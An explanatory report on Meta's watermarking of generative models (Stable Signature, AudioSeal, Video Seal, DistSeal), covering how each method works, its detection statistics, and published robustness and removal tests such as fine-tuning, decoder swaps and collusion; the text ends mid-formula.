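# Meta's Case for Building Watermarks into Openly Released Generative Models

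## Why open release defeats ordinary watermarks, and how Stable Signature responds

A digital watermark is a signal in an image, sound, video or text that software can detect but people do not notice. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) traces the word to papermaking in thirteenth-century Italy, where wires in the mould left a design visible when the sheet was held up to the light. Digital watermarks followed in the early 1990s to protect films, music and pictures from unauthorised copying. Interest has revived since about 2020 because generative models produce pictures, speech and prose that people often cannot tell from human work. If a developer marks everything its model produces, a social network or newsroom can later check where a picture came from.

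Watermarking a model's output is easy while the developer runs the model on its own servers, because users receive only marked content. It is much harder when the model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and change it. Since 2023, researchers at Meta's FAIR laboratory (Fundamental AI Research) have argued that a developer can release an image generator openly and still have its pictures marked. Their main example is Stable Signature, a method they developed with the French research institute Inria.

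### One line of code

Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image generator, came with a watermark. Its code first generated the picture, and a separate routine then wrote a mark into the picture's frequency components. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) and *WOUAF* (Kim, 2024) both point out that anyone running the code could turn the watermark off by "commenting out" a single line, which means typing a symbol in front of it so that the computer skips it. The generator itself still works exactly as before. Meta's announcement of its method, *Stable Signature* (2023), cites a count of more than 11 billion images already made with models from three open source repositories.

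Fernandez and colleagues argue that detecting generated images without watermarks, by looking for the statistical traces that generators leave behind, fails at scale. The best such detector they knew of caught half of generated images while wrongly flagging about 1 ordinary image in 100. On a platform that receives a billion images a day, that means about 10 million false alarms.

Stable Diffusion's original watermark is post-hoc, meaning that a separate step adds it after the model generates the content. An in-model watermark comes from the model's own weights, so there is no separate step to skip. Fernandez also describes "out-of-model" watermarks, which change the generation procedure but not the weights. Tree-Ring, for instance, puts a ring-shaped pattern in the random noise an image generator starts from. In an open release, this is no safer than a post-hoc watermark, because whoever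 runs the code also chooses the noise.

*Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, acknowledges that post-hoc watermarking has become the industry's usual choice because it is flexible and works with any model. It rates the method's security for open releases as weak to nonexistent, because users can still delete the line of code that adds the watermark.

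### Meta's argument

The case for building the mark in comes down to five claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. A developer can put the mark into the weights, so that every output carries it. A demonstration settles this: train such a model and read the mark back from its pictures.
2. Doing so is cheap. The evidence is training time, hardware, and any delay when the model generates.
3. The mark does not harm the images. Comparisons between the marked and unmarked versions of one generator bear on this.
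4. The mark survives ordinary edits such as cropping and compression. Researchers test this by editing marked pictures and counting the bits they can still read.
5. Someone who holds the weights cannot easily remove the mark. Only tests in which the user alters the model can support this. No number of cropped pictures will do.

Stable Signature's most important claim is that someone who has the model's weights cannot easily remove the watermark. Good post-hoc watermarks also take little compute, are hard to see and are hard to crop away, and in Fernandez and colleagues' comparison, one post-hoc method was slightly more robust to edits. If users could remove an in-model watermark as easily as they delete a line of code, a developer planning an open release would gain little by building it in.

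### The latent decoder

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the family of generators that includes Stable Diffusion. These models use an autoencoder to compress pictures. Its encoder turns a picture into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns the latent back into pixels. With the compression factor that Stable Signature uses, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. A second network, the diffusion model, determines what the picture will show. It starts from a grid of random noise and removes the noise step by step (50 steps in the Stable Signature tests), following the user's text prompt. The decoder then turns the resulting latent into a picture in a single pass.

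Every picture therefore leaves through the decoder, whatever the prompt. Fernandez and colleagues retrain that part and nothing else.

### Training the extractor

The method needs a way to read marks before it can make any, so the researchers adapted HiDDeN, an established design in which two small networks, an embedder and an extractor, train together. The embedder takes a photograph and a random 48-bit message and produces a pattern the same size as the photograph. The training program multiplies the pattern by 0.3, adds it to the photograph, and then damages the result at random. It may crop or resize the image, and half of the time it applies JPEG compression. The extractor receives the damaged image and outputs 48 numbers, one for each bit, with a positive number read as 1 and a negative number as 0.

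Training adjusts both networks to reduce the message loss, a standard measure of error known as binary cross-entropy:

L_m = −Σ [ m_i log σ(m′_i) + (1 − m_i) log(1 − σ(m′_i)) ]

Here m_i is the i-th bit of the true message, m′_i is the extractor's output for that bit, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is close to zero when every output is firmly on the correct side, and it grows quickly when an output is firmly on the wrong side. The whole stage takes about a day on eight GPUs, according to the supplement to *The Stable Signature*. The same extractor then works for any number of signatures.

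The researchers then discarded the embedder. Nobody would publish the pictures it had marked, so the researchers could drop the training terms that normally keep a watermark invisible. This made the extractor more accurate, which left room for a longer message.

The extractor needed one more correction, because it outputs 48 bits even for ordinary, unmarked pictures, and the later statistics assume that these bits behave like 48 tosses of a fair coin. At first, one bit came out as 1 about 95% of the time, so any signature with a 1 in that position would have matched nearly every ordinary photograph on that bit. Other bits were correlated with each other. The researchers therefore ran the extractor on 10,000 ordinary photographs, measured the average of each output and the correlations among them, and added a final layer that subtracts the averages, removes the correlations and puts all the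 outputs on the same scale, an operation called whitening. This helped a good deal, but on unmarked images from the researchers' own generator, the most biased bit still came out as 1 in 68% of cases, compared with at most 52% in simulated coin tosses.

### Fine-tuning the decoder

The developer now fixes a signature, the string of 48 bits that this copy of the model will hide in its pictures, and fine-tunes the decoder, which means training the finished network a little further for a new goal. No diffusion takes place during this stage. The program takes an ordinary photograph and encodes it into a latent, then decodes that latent twice, once with the original decoder and once with the copy under training. The extractor, whose weights no longer change, reads 48 bits from the new copy's picture. Two errors go into the total loss:

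L = L_m + 0.2 × L_i

The message loss L_m measures how far the extracted bits are from the signature. The perceptual loss L_i measures how different the two decoded pictures look, using a formula modelled on human vision because people notice changes less in busy texture than in a clear sky. Each update to the decoder therefore moves the extracted bits closer to the signature while keeping the pictures close to the originals. A hundred updates, each using four photographs, take about one minute on a single GPU.

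The fine-tuning procedure uses the signature only in its loss. The published model differs from the original only in slight changes to the decoder's weights, so it contains no stored signature or separate watermarking routine. Generation takes no longer than before, whereas the post-hoc methods in Fernandez and colleagues' comparison needed between 0.11 and 0.45 seconds per image. The claim that the watermark takes little compute seems well supported, at least for a developer who already has a latent diffusion model to release.

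The weight of 0.2 is a compromise. Raising it to 0.8 brought the marked pictures closer to the originals, from 29.7 to 31.4 decibels on PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel measure of similarity, but reduced the share of bits that the extractor read correctly after a combination of edits from 90% to 85%. The researchers concede that about 30 decibels is a little low for watermarking, but argue that the public will never have the unmarked version to compare, so a picture only needs to be free of visible flaws. For pictures generated from text prompts, marking improved FID, which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, by 0.3 points. This is good evidence that marking does not make pictures worse on average, though a score for a whole set can miss a flaw in a single image.

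### Why customised models keep the mark

People who download an image generator usually modify it. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the most popular modifications, which fine-tunes a diffusion model on three to five photographs of a subject, such as a particular dog, until a rare word in the prompt produces images of that dog in whatever setting the user describes. Retraining all of the diffusion model's layers gave the best likenesses, so a hobbyist could damage a watermark stored in those layers without meaning to.

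Stable Signature puts its mark in the decoder. DreamBooth changes which latents the model produces, but the decoder still turns them into marked pixels. Because of this design, Meta expects the mark to survive DreamBooth and two other common tools, Textual Inversion and ControlNet. Fernandez and colleagues support this reasoning by reading the signature from edited, inpainted and enlarged pictures, as well as from those made with text prompts.

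Stable Signature puts its mark in the decoder, which a user can replace. Rombach and colleagues recommend their autoencoder partly because developers can train it once and reuse it for many diffusion models, so decoders are to some degree interchangeable. Rebuffi and colleagues, whose newer method can mark either the decoder or the diffusion model, describe the tradeoff. A mark in the decoder is unaffected by changes to the diffusion model, but a user can remove it by swapping the decoder. A mark in the diffusion model survives that swap but can fade under fine-tuning. Meta also acknowledged in 2023 that Stable Signature does not carry over to generators that work without a latent.

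### Detection: is it from this model?

To check whether its model made a picture found online, the developer runs the extractor and counts how many of the 48 extracted bits match the signature. A perfect reading gives 48 matches, while an unrelated picture gives around 24, since each bit has an even chance of matching. The developer sets a threshold τ between these two numbers and flags every picture with at least τ matches.

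The false positive rate is the probability that an unmarked picture gets flagged anyway. If the bits behave like fair coins, it follows from counting:

FPR(τ) = [ C(48, τ) + C(48, τ+1) + … + C(48, 48) ] / 2^48

C(48, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 48 bits match. In their conference paper, Fernandez and colleagues start this sum one term too late for their flagging rule. Fernandez corrects the error in the thesis.

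A threshold of 41 matching bits gives a false positive probability of about 3 in 10 million. There are 2^48, or about 281 trillion, possible 48-bit strings, and 87,825,941 of them match the signature in at least 41 places. A threshold of 40 would raise the probability to 1.7 in a million, so 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps it below one in a million. The signature can still be detected if editing corrupts up to seven bits.

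| Matches required, out of 48 | False positive rate, one signature | False positive rate, 1,000 signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.7 in a million | 1.7 in a thousand |
| 41 | 3.1 in 10 million | 3.1 in 10,000 |
| 43 | 6.8 in a billion | 6.8 in a million |
| 44 | 7.6 in 10 billion | 7.6 in 10 million |

On the platform with a billion uploads a day, a threshold of 41 would produce about 300 false alarms daily, compared with 10 million for the passive detector.

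All of this depends on the coin-toss assumption, which whitening satisfies only approximately. The researchers checked it by running the extractor on 1.4 million unmarked photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and comparing the bits with ten random signatures. The observed false positive rate matched the formula almost perfectly, and below one in a million it was slightly lower than predicted, so the formula was conservative there. This supports using the formula for thresholds around 41. But fourteen million comparisons are too few to confirm a rate of one in a billion, which the paper's headline detection figures use, so the formula is untested at that rate. The check also used photographs, while the leftover bias in the bits appeared in unmarked generated pictures.

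### Identification: whose copy?

Because fine-tuning takes a minute, a developer can give every customer a decoder with a different signature. The developer can then also identify which copy made a suspicious picture. They extract the 48 bits once, compare them with every signature on file, and attribute the picture to the closest one, provided that the number of matching bits reaches the threshold.

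Each extra signature gives an unmarked picture another chance to match by accident. With N signatures the false positive rate is 1 − (1 − FPR(τ))^N, which for small rates is roughly N times the rate for one signature. At 1,000 signatures, a threshold of 41 matching bits would wrongly flag about 3 unmarked pictures in 10,000. To get back below one in a million, the developer must raise the threshold to 44. Tracing more users therefore makes edited pictures harder to recognise, because a picture can have at most four misread bits instead of seven.

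Accusing the wrong customer is a much smaller danger. Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 decoders, generated 100 pictures with each, and never attributed a picture to the wrong decoder. Two random signatures differ in about 24 places, so a picture that matches one signature in 44 places is very unlikely to match another more closely.

Identifying which user made a picture requires giving each user a copy of the model with its own signature. A company that licenses its model to a few hundred firms can do that. But when a model is posted on a public website as a single file, everyone who downloads it gets the same signature, and a match can show at most which model, or which version of it, made the picture.

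## Tests on edited images, sound and video

Detection depends on how many of the watermark's 48 bits survive until someone checks the picture. People crop pictures, brighten them and post them on sites that compress them again. Fernandez and colleagues therefore made the same changes to watermarked pictures and counted the bits the extractor still read correctly.

### Stable Signature's edit tests

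The researchers used an internal model of the same type as Stable Diffusion, with 2.2 billion parameters, trained on 330 million licensed pictures with captions. Using it in place of Stable Diffusion probably matters little, because it has the same public autoencoder as the open-source generators, and the mark sits in the autoencoder's decoder. The researchers fine-tuned the decoder with 10 random signatures, generated 1,000 pictures with each from captions in the research collection MS-COCO, and averaged the results.

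For a false positive rate of one in a billion, a picture must match at least 44 of the signature's 48 bits. At that threshold, the extractor detected 99% of unedited pictures and 84% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their area. It detected 65% of pictures that were cropped to half their area, brightened by 50% and compressed as JPEGs at quality 80. At a false positive rate of one in a million, detection of pictures cropped to a tenth of their area rises above 90%.

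The researchers measured these detection rates but calculated the false positive rates from the coin-toss formula, which they could not check at rates as low as one in a billion.

They also reported bit accuracy, the share of hidden bits that the extractor reads correctly, for a longer list of edits. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Edit | Bit accuracy | Average matches, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
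| None | 99% | 47.5 |
| Text laid over the picture | 99% | 47.5 |
| Brightness doubled | 97% | 46.6 |
| Crop to 10% | 95% | 45.6 |
| Crop, brightness and JPEG 80 together | 92% | 44.2 |
| Resizing by a factor of 0.7 | 91% | 43.7 |
| JPEG at quality 50 | 88% | 42.2 |

A bit accuracy of 92% amounts to 44.2 matching bits on average, barely above the threshold of 44, which is why about a third of the pictures with combined edits went undetected. JPEG compression at quality 50, which anyone can apply in a photo editor with a single setting, brings the average below the threshold, so the extractor would probably miss a large share of those pictures at the strictest detection setting.

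The weakest result came from inpainting, in which the generator repaints part of an existing picture. When the researchers pasted only the repainted region, on average 27% of the picture, into the original photograph, bit accuracy was 89% before any editing and 78% after the combined edits. At 78%, about 37 bits match, which is too few to detect the watermark even at a false positive rate of one in a million. Someone falsifying a real photograph may well use this method.

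The mark resists edits because of how the extractor was trained. In a smaller experiment with 16-bit messages, the researchers trained one extractor on edited pictures and another on unedited ones. Both could read the mark after crops and brightness changes. After JPEG compression at quality 50, the extractor trained on edited pictures scored 90%, while the other scored 50%, no better than guessing. Resizing and rotation gave similar gaps. A good score on an edit used in training is therefore weak evidence of how well the mark survives an edit that the training left out.

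Tracing a picture to one user is harder than detecting it. With 100,000 signatures on file, keeping false alarms below one in a million raises the threshold to 46 matching bits out of 48. Fernandez and colleagues identified the right user for 98% of unedited pictures and 40% of those with the combined edits. They fine-tuned 1,000 decoders and simulated the other users by adding signatures that no picture carried. They argue that 40% may still deter misuse, since someone who publishes three such pictures has about an 80% chance of being identified. That calculation treats the three pictures as independent, so a user who always makes pictures with plain backgrounds, or always compresses them heavily, would face a lower risk.

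The bit accuracy of the post-hoc, frequency-based watermark that came with Stable Diffusion fell from 86% on unedited pictures to 51% after the combined edits, so ordinary editing could destroy the mark even if nobody deleted the line of code that adds it. HiDDeN, another post-hoc method, reached 98%, against 92% for Stable Signature. The researchers object that HiDDeN's output bits do not behave like coin tosses, so the formula cannot guarantee its false positive rate. But whitening largely fixed the same fault in their own extractor, and it might do the same for HiDDeN. On resistance to edits alone, these results give a developer no reason to prefer an in-model watermark.

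### Image quality

PSNR compares a marked picture with the one the original decoder makes from the same latent. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, it equals −10 log₁₀(MSE), where MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. Stable Signature's score of about 30 decibels means an MSE of about 0.001, or a typical difference of about 3% of the full brightness range.

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones and needs no matching pairs. Both sets go through an image-recognition network, and FID measures how much the average and spread of the network's outputs differ. Lower scores mean the sets are more alike. Marking lowered FID by 0.3 points for text-guided editing, as it did for text prompts, but raised it by 0.6 for inpainting and left it unchanged for enlargement. These small changes in both directions suggest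 that the mark has little effect on overall quality.

The decoder had learned to change textured areas, where people rarely notice changes, and to leave plain backgrounds alone. This helps explain how a difference of 3% can go unnoticed. It also explains some of the missed watermarks in unedited pictures, because a very uniform picture has few textured areas to hold a mark.

### Meta's public claims

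When Meta announced the method on 6 October 2023, it made broader claims than the paper does. It wrote that Stable Signature "closes the potential for removing the watermark" by rooting the mark in the model. The claim is fair for the one-line deletion, since there is no longer a line to delete, but as a general claim it conflicts with the results of attacks the researchers had carried out themselves.

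In one test, Fernandez and colleagues passed marked pictures through neural autoencoders, which compress a picture and rebuild it. With most autoencoders, bit accuracy came close to chance only when the picture was noticeably damaged, falling below 26 decibels. The original, unmarked version of the generator's own autoencoder erased the mark while keeping the picture above 29 decibels, almost as close to the original as the marked picture had been. The researchers call access to this version a strong assumption about the attacker, because a developer need not publish it. But anyone could download the one used in their tests.

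Access to the extractor made removal even easier. An attacker could adjust a picture slightly until the extractor output a random message, or add another user's signature to an ordinary photograph to frame that user. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the developer should keep the extractor private. Meta's announcement also describes third parties checking pictures, which would require either giving them the extractor or running a checking service for them.

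Meta also wrote that the watermark will likely remain no matter how a person transforms an image. This claim is defensible for the edits in the table at a moderate threshold, but the inpainting and autoencoder results show that it does not hold for every transformation.

The announcement's comparison with passive detectors has firmer support. Meta reported that Stable Signature finds about as many edited pictures as the best passive detector, with a false positive rate of one in 10 billion instead of one in 100. That would cut the 10 million daily false alarms to one every ten days. This rate is also calculated, but even a serious error in the formula would leave the watermark with far fewer false alarms. However, Stable Signature can recognise only pictures from models that carry its mark, while a passive detector can examine pictures from generators without a watermark.

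Meta acknowledged some limits but did not mention the removal attacks. It said that the method might not suit future generators because it needs a latent representation, and that the industry had no common standard for labelling generated content. Meta was still exploring how to use the research in its own models.

### AudioSeal

Using cloned speech to change one word in a genuine recording can reverse the recording's meaning. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presented AudioSeal, which can locate the marked part of a recording to within one audio sample, or 1/16,000 of a second.

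AudioSeal trains two networks together, a generator and a detector. The generator receives a recording and outputs a watermark, a faint sound of the same length, which the program adds to the recording. The detector estimates the probability that the watermark is present at each audio sample. During training, the program picks five short stretches of each one-second clip and usually replaces them with the unmarked original, silence or another recording, so the detector must learn where the watermark starts and stops. The program then applies an edit, such as added noise or a change of speed, most often one of those on which the detector is doing worst.

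To keep the mark inaudible, the researchers used auditory masking, the tendency of a sound to hide a quieter one at the same time and a similar pitch. They divided the speech and the watermark into frequency bands and short time windows. For band b and window w, they calculated the difference in loudness:

l(b,w) = Loudness(watermark) − Loudness(speech)

The training loss is a weighted sum of these differences, with the largest weights where the watermark is loudest relative to the speech. Training therefore concentrates on the places where a listener might notice the watermark. In a listening test, marked clips scored 77 out of 100, compared with 80 for the unmarked originals and 72 for clips marked with WavMark, the leading earlier method.

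Gesny et al. (2026) treat checking for a watermark as a detection problem and reading a message from it as a communication problem. AudioSeal's detector handles these tasks separately. One output shows whether the watermark is present, and 16 optional outputs carry a message that identifies the model version.

San Roman and colleagues tested detection on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked ten-second clips, mostly with stronger edits than those in training. Averaged over 15 conditions, AudioSeal classified 96% of clips correctly and WavMark 85%. AudioSeal was almost perfect after MP3 compression and a 25% increase in speed. A high-pass filter, which removes low frequencies, nearly defeated the detector, which flagged 82% of marked clips but also 60% of unmarked ones. WavMark remained accurate after that filter but failed completely when the researchers removed high frequencies.

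These figures somewhat overstate how well both systems perform, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each edit separately. A platform has to set its threshold before it knows how someone has edited a clip. The results also aren't comparable with Stable Signature's. AudioSeal's average false positive rate was 4%, mostly because of the high-pass filter, and a test with 10,000 unmarked clips cannot establish a rate near one in a billion.

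AudioSeal located the mark very accurately. When one second of a ten-second clip was marked, the marked stretch and the stretch AudioSeal flagged overlapped for 99% of their combined length, compared with 35% for WavMark. AudioSeal was less accurate at identifying which model version had produced a clip. With 10,000 versions on file, it detected and correctly attributed 56% of clips, averaged over the edits, and attributed about 12% of the detected clips to the wrong version. Its 16-bit messages allow only 65,536 combinations, so with 10,000 in use, misreading one bit often produces another version's message. Stable Signature uses 48 bits, so a misread bit is much less likely to produce another version's signature.

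The researchers also attacked their own watermark. An attacker with a copy of the detector could add calculated noise that raised the detection error by around 80% while the speech still sounded good. Attackers who trained a substitute detector had to degrade the sound badly to get even a smaller effect. San Roman and colleagues conclude that developers can publish the training code but must keep the detector's weights private, much as the Stable Signature researchers had advised for their extractor.

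### Video Seal

Video is harder to watermark because marking every frame takes a lot of computing and compression removes much of the mark. A video codec such as H.264 stores a few complete frames and describes the others mainly by how they differ from their neighbours, which discards much of the fine detail that a watermark relies on. *Video Seal* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with a 96-bit watermark.

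The embedder shrinks every fourth frame to 256 by 256 pixels, calculates a faint pattern, enlarges it to the frame's full size and adds it to that frame and the next three. The extractor reads each frame separately and averages the results over the clip, so errors in individual frames tend to cancel out.

Compression was harder to include in training. Training improves the embedder by tracing the extractor's errors backwards through every step in between, which requires knowing how a small change in each step's input alters its output. Ordinary codec software cannot provide this information, so the researchers ran the real codec on the marked video but traced errors backwards as if the codec had changed nothing. They trained on still images first and added video later, because training on video alone barely worked.

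Meta's researchers knew of no earlier video watermarking model that the public could download, so they adapted five image watermarks for comparison. After combinations of compression, cropping and brightness changes, Video Seal read 73% of bits correctly, while the others read between 49% and 61%. After compression alone, Video Seal read 85% of its 96 bits correctly, and MBRS, an older image method, read 79% of its 256 bits. The MBRS result is stronger statistical evidence that a mark is present because many more bits agree. Video Seal's advantage is therefore on crops, rotations and mixed edits.

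The researchers say that most marked videos would be detectable with fewer than one false alarm in a million after one demanding combination of edits, which included cropping away half of the picture. Their evidence is thin because the average result corresponded to about a 0.8-in-a-million probability of a chance match. That only just meets the standard, so many individual clips may have fallen short.

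Video Seal's mark can also be noticeable despite its high PSNR scores. Marked videos averaged 48 decibels, far above Stable Signature's 30, but Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues acknowledge that the mark leaves blobs that can annoy viewers in some videos. PSNR is evidently a poor guide to what people notice, particularly in moving images.

AudioSeal and Video Seal are both post-hoc methods, meaning they add the watermark to finished audio or video. San Roman and colleagues recommend AudioSeal for speech services that developers run on their own servers, where users cannot skip the marking step. Users of an openly released model could delete that step, a weakness that Rebuffi and colleagues point out in all post-hoc methods. Post-hoc marking can still serve other purposes, such as verifying who posted a video first, a use included in Meta's *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025). An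 in-model watermark cannot do this for video filmed with a camera.

### Tests by outsiders

All the figures so far come from the people who built the watermarks. NeuronFeed's *Meta's Stable Signature watermark fails accuracy tests* reports that the security researcher Neal Krawetz tested Stable Signature in 2026 and found it less accurate than claimed. The article doesn't give an error rate for Stable Signature or identify which edits caused the shortfall. It reports that in Krawetz's earlier tests, Google's SynthID detected about 95% of marked images instead of the claimed 99.97%, and Adobe's TrustMark wrongly flagged 10% to 20% of unmarked ones.

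The news agency Reuters tested Content Seal, the watermark in Meta's image generator Muse Image, which is different from Stable Signature. Reuters generated 40 pictures, and Meta's public detector recognised all of them. After Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size, the detector missed 55%, as *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes* reports in The Next Web. With only 40 pictures, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%, but even 40% is poor for such a common edit. Stable Signature had done better in the laboratory on a much more severe crop. The difference could come from the watermark or from a stricter detection threshold, since a company that fears false accusations may accept more misses.

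Researchers at the University of Waterloo deliberately tried to remove watermarks. They reasoned that an invisible mark that is hard to edit away must alter how brightness varies across the picture. Their program, UnMarker, looks for unusual patterns in that variation and distorts them, without knowing which generator made the picture. It succeeded more than half of the time against systems including SynthID and Stable Signature, according to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*. Because an attacker needs only one method that works, average results across common edits are a poor guide to how well a watermark resists deliberate removal.

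Edit tests are useful for comparing watermarks and finding the edits that defeat them, but they all start with a marked picture. For an openly released model, the share of all its pictures that a platform can detect is roughly the share made with intact copies multiplied by the detection rate for those pictures. If 30% of the pictures came from copies whose users had removed the watermark, a detection rate of 84% would fall to 59% overall, and no extractor could raise it above 70%.

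## Tests in which the user alters the model

A user who alters the model can remove the watermark from every picture the model makes afterwards, whereas editing a picture can remove it only from that picture. The user can also post the altered file for others to download.

Many users change a model's weights for harmless reasons. To save memory, they round the weights to fewer distinct values (quantisation) or set the smallest ones to zero (pruning). Fernandez tested both on marked decoders. With every weight rounded to 4 bits, the extractor still read 99% of the signature's bits correctly, and with 60% of the weights pruned, it read 95%. Picture quality fell faster than bit accuracy, so people who compress a model are unlikely to lose the mark by accident.

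### Model purification

Fernandez and colleagues also tried to remove the mark with an attack they call model purification. The attacker fine-tunes the decoder again without the message loss, training it only to reproduce images faithfully. The researchers ran this for up to 1,600 updates, sixteen times as many as it took to add the mark. Artifacts appeared before bit accuracy had fallen far, so they concluded that it is difficult to remove much of the mark without spoiling the images. Kim reports the same pattern for WOUAF, another method that marks the decoder.

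The 2023 measurements were encouraging, but they covered only one simple recipe, and an attacker can try others. In a Duke University study, *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) further fine-tuned a marked copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Over 94% of its pictures then escaped detection, with little loss of quality. Fernandez accepts this result in a footnote to the thesis. Those 2023 measurements still hold for the recipe tested, but they no longer support the conclusion that removing the mark must reduce picture quality.

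Researchers still use the 2023 test. *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (2025) repeats it for a new design. *FedOT* (2026), which watermarks image generators that several parties train together, reports that purification raised FID from below 22 to above 26, and concludes that removal "inevitably" harms the images. That doesn't follow, because if a better procedure defeated Stable Signature after the simple one had failed, a better procedure might also defeat a new method that resists the simple one.

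Fernandez instead defends watermarks as a way to "keep honest people honest". Criminal organisations and hostile states can train their own unmarked models, so no watermark will stop them. The aim is to discourage 99% of people by making removal difficult and deliberate, and perhaps illegal, as with copy protection for films. This standard is reasonable for a service that developers run on their own servers. It is weaker for open weights, because one skilled person can remove the watermark and share a copy that others can download as easily as the original. Much would then depend on whether hosting sites such as Hugging Face refuse unmarked copies. Fernandez raises that possibility and says it needs guidance from regulators.

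### Collusion between users

A developer who gives each customer a different signature faces another problem, because two customers can average the weights of their decoders. Fernandez and colleagues tested this on ten random pairs of decoders, generating 100 pictures with each averaged model. Where the two signatures had the same bit, the extractor still read that bit. Where they differed, its output was random. With six-bit signatures, the result would look like this:

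| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user's signature | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second user's signature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bits read from the averaged model | 1 | random | 1 | random | 0 | random |

Two random 48-bit signatures agree in about 24 places. A picture from the averaged model matches either user's signature in those 24 places and, by chance, in about half of the others, for a total of about 36 matches. Detection with fewer than one false alarm in a million requires 41 matches, and tracing a picture among 1,000 users requires 44. Most pictures from the averaged model would therefore be neither detected nor traced.

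The surviving bits, which the colluders' signatures have in common, can still help identify the colluders. Researchers who study "traitor tracing" have designed sets of signatures for this purpose. Fernandez and colleagues suggest using such sets, though they did not choose their own signatures that way. Collusion threatens only licensed copies, because averaging two identical copies of a public file changes nothing.

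### The unmarked original

The original, unmarked autoencoder erased the mark so well in the edit tests because it changes a picture in the same range of detail as the mark. Fernandez and colleagues responded that the developer does not have to distribute this autoencoder.

The autoencoder in these tests was already public as part of Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it is too late to keep it private. Someone who downloads a marked version of Stable Diffusion can swap in the old decoder, which fits the same model, instead of removing the watermark from each picture. The built-in watermark therefore fails for Stable Diffusion, the researchers' main example of why open models need one.

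A developer building a new generator could train a new autoencoder, watermark its decoder before release and keep the original private. This would protect against users swapping in the unmarked original, but not against users fine-tuning the marked copy to remove the watermark.

### Keeping the extractor private

An attacker who has the extractor can erase or forge signatures, so Fernandez and colleagues want developers to keep it private. Fernandez considers forgery potentially more serious. A forged signature could, for example, discredit a real photograph.

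But secrecy makes independent checking difficult. If only the developer can read the mark, a newsroom has to take the developer's word for the result, and the developer may have an interest in the answer. Fernandez describes this as being "both judge and jury" and wrote in January 2025 that there was no record of anyone but a model's owner detecting that model's watermark. The thesis proposes that trusted, unbiased bodies run detection, but leaves open who they should be.

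The developer could instead offer an online service that checks pictures without revealing the extractor's weights, but attackers can learn from its answers. *Decoder Gradient Shields* (2026) warns that such access may be enough to expose how a watermark works, and proposes defences that disturb the service's calculations so that attackers learn less. These defences do not cover an attacker who trains a substitute extractor. Ideally, anyone could check a mark but only the developer could add or remove it, much as anyone can verify a digital signature that only one person can produce. Fernandez says that existing schemes of this kind need too much computation for wide use.

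Even a perfectly kept secret would not solve the open-weights problem. Purification does not use the extractor at all.

### Marking the training data

If a decoder is easy to replace, a developer can try to put the watermark in a part that is hard to replace. This matters more for audio than for images, because audio decoders take little compute to train and people often swap them. *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) therefore watermarks the music used to train the generator.

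The researchers worked with MusicGen, Meta's music generator. Its language model predicts a sequence of tokens, each from a fixed list of short sound codes, and its decoder turns the tokens into sound. The researchers first trained a version of AudioSeal whose watermark survives when sound is converted into tokens. They used it to watermark 20,000 hours of licensed music, converted the music into tokens and trained the language model on them from scratch. The model learned to produce tokens that carry the watermark.

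Listeners rated the marked and unmarked models about equally. The detector flagged 98.6% of clips from the smaller marked model, with about 2 false alarms in 10,000. When the researchers replaced the decoder, the detector still classified 99% of clips correctly with one substitute and 95% with another.

They then fine-tuned the smaller model on a different, unmarked music collection of similar size, using five learning rates, which set how much each update changes the weights. FAD, the audio counterpart of FID, measures how far the generated music has moved from the music the marked model was trained on.

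| Learning rate, relative to the lowest | Clips detected, at 1 false alarm in 1,000 | FAD |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 98.3% | 2.07 |
| 1 | 76.5% | 2.91 |
| 2.5 | 45.6% | 3.15 |
| 10 | 7.9% | 3.34 |
| 25 | 1.9% | 3.74 |
| 50 | 1.8% | 3.64 |
| New model trained only on the unmarked music | – | 3.84 |

Detection stays above 75% after fine-tuning only at the lowest learning rate tested. At ten times that rate, the watermark is almost useless. The paper's summary gives the 75% figure without this condition.

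San Roman and colleagues reply that heavy fine-tuning leaves a model about as far from the original music as one trained from scratch, so starting from the marked model may not be worthwhile. But a model that has learned from different music should move away from the original music whether or not it sounds worse, so a higher FAD is weak evidence of lost quality. The fine-tuning also took only a tenth as many passes through the data as the original training, so a user who starts from the marked model still benefits by avoiding most of the training.

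The researchers say the method's main drawback is that it requires training from scratch. Its watermark also survives most edits less well than one AudioSeal adds afterwards, and they recommend adding the watermark afterwards wherever possible.

### DistSeal

DistSeal, the method that Rebuffi and colleagues published in January 2026 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML that year, can add a mark to an image generator that already exists. It begins with a separate watermarker that works on the latent instead of the finished picture:

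z_w = z + ε W(z, m)

Here z is the original latent, m is a 64-bit message, W is the embedder that calculates the change, and ε sets its strength. The decoder turns the marked latent z_w into a picture, the training program edits the picture, and an extractor estimates the message from the edited picture. At this stage a user could still skip the watermarker. The researchers remove that option by distillation, training one network to reproduce what another system does, and they can do this in two places.

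The first is the decoder. It receives an ordinary latent and learns to produce the picture that the original decoder would have made from the marked one. Its loss is

L = L_rec(D₀(z_w), D(z)) + λ L_w(E(D(z)), m)

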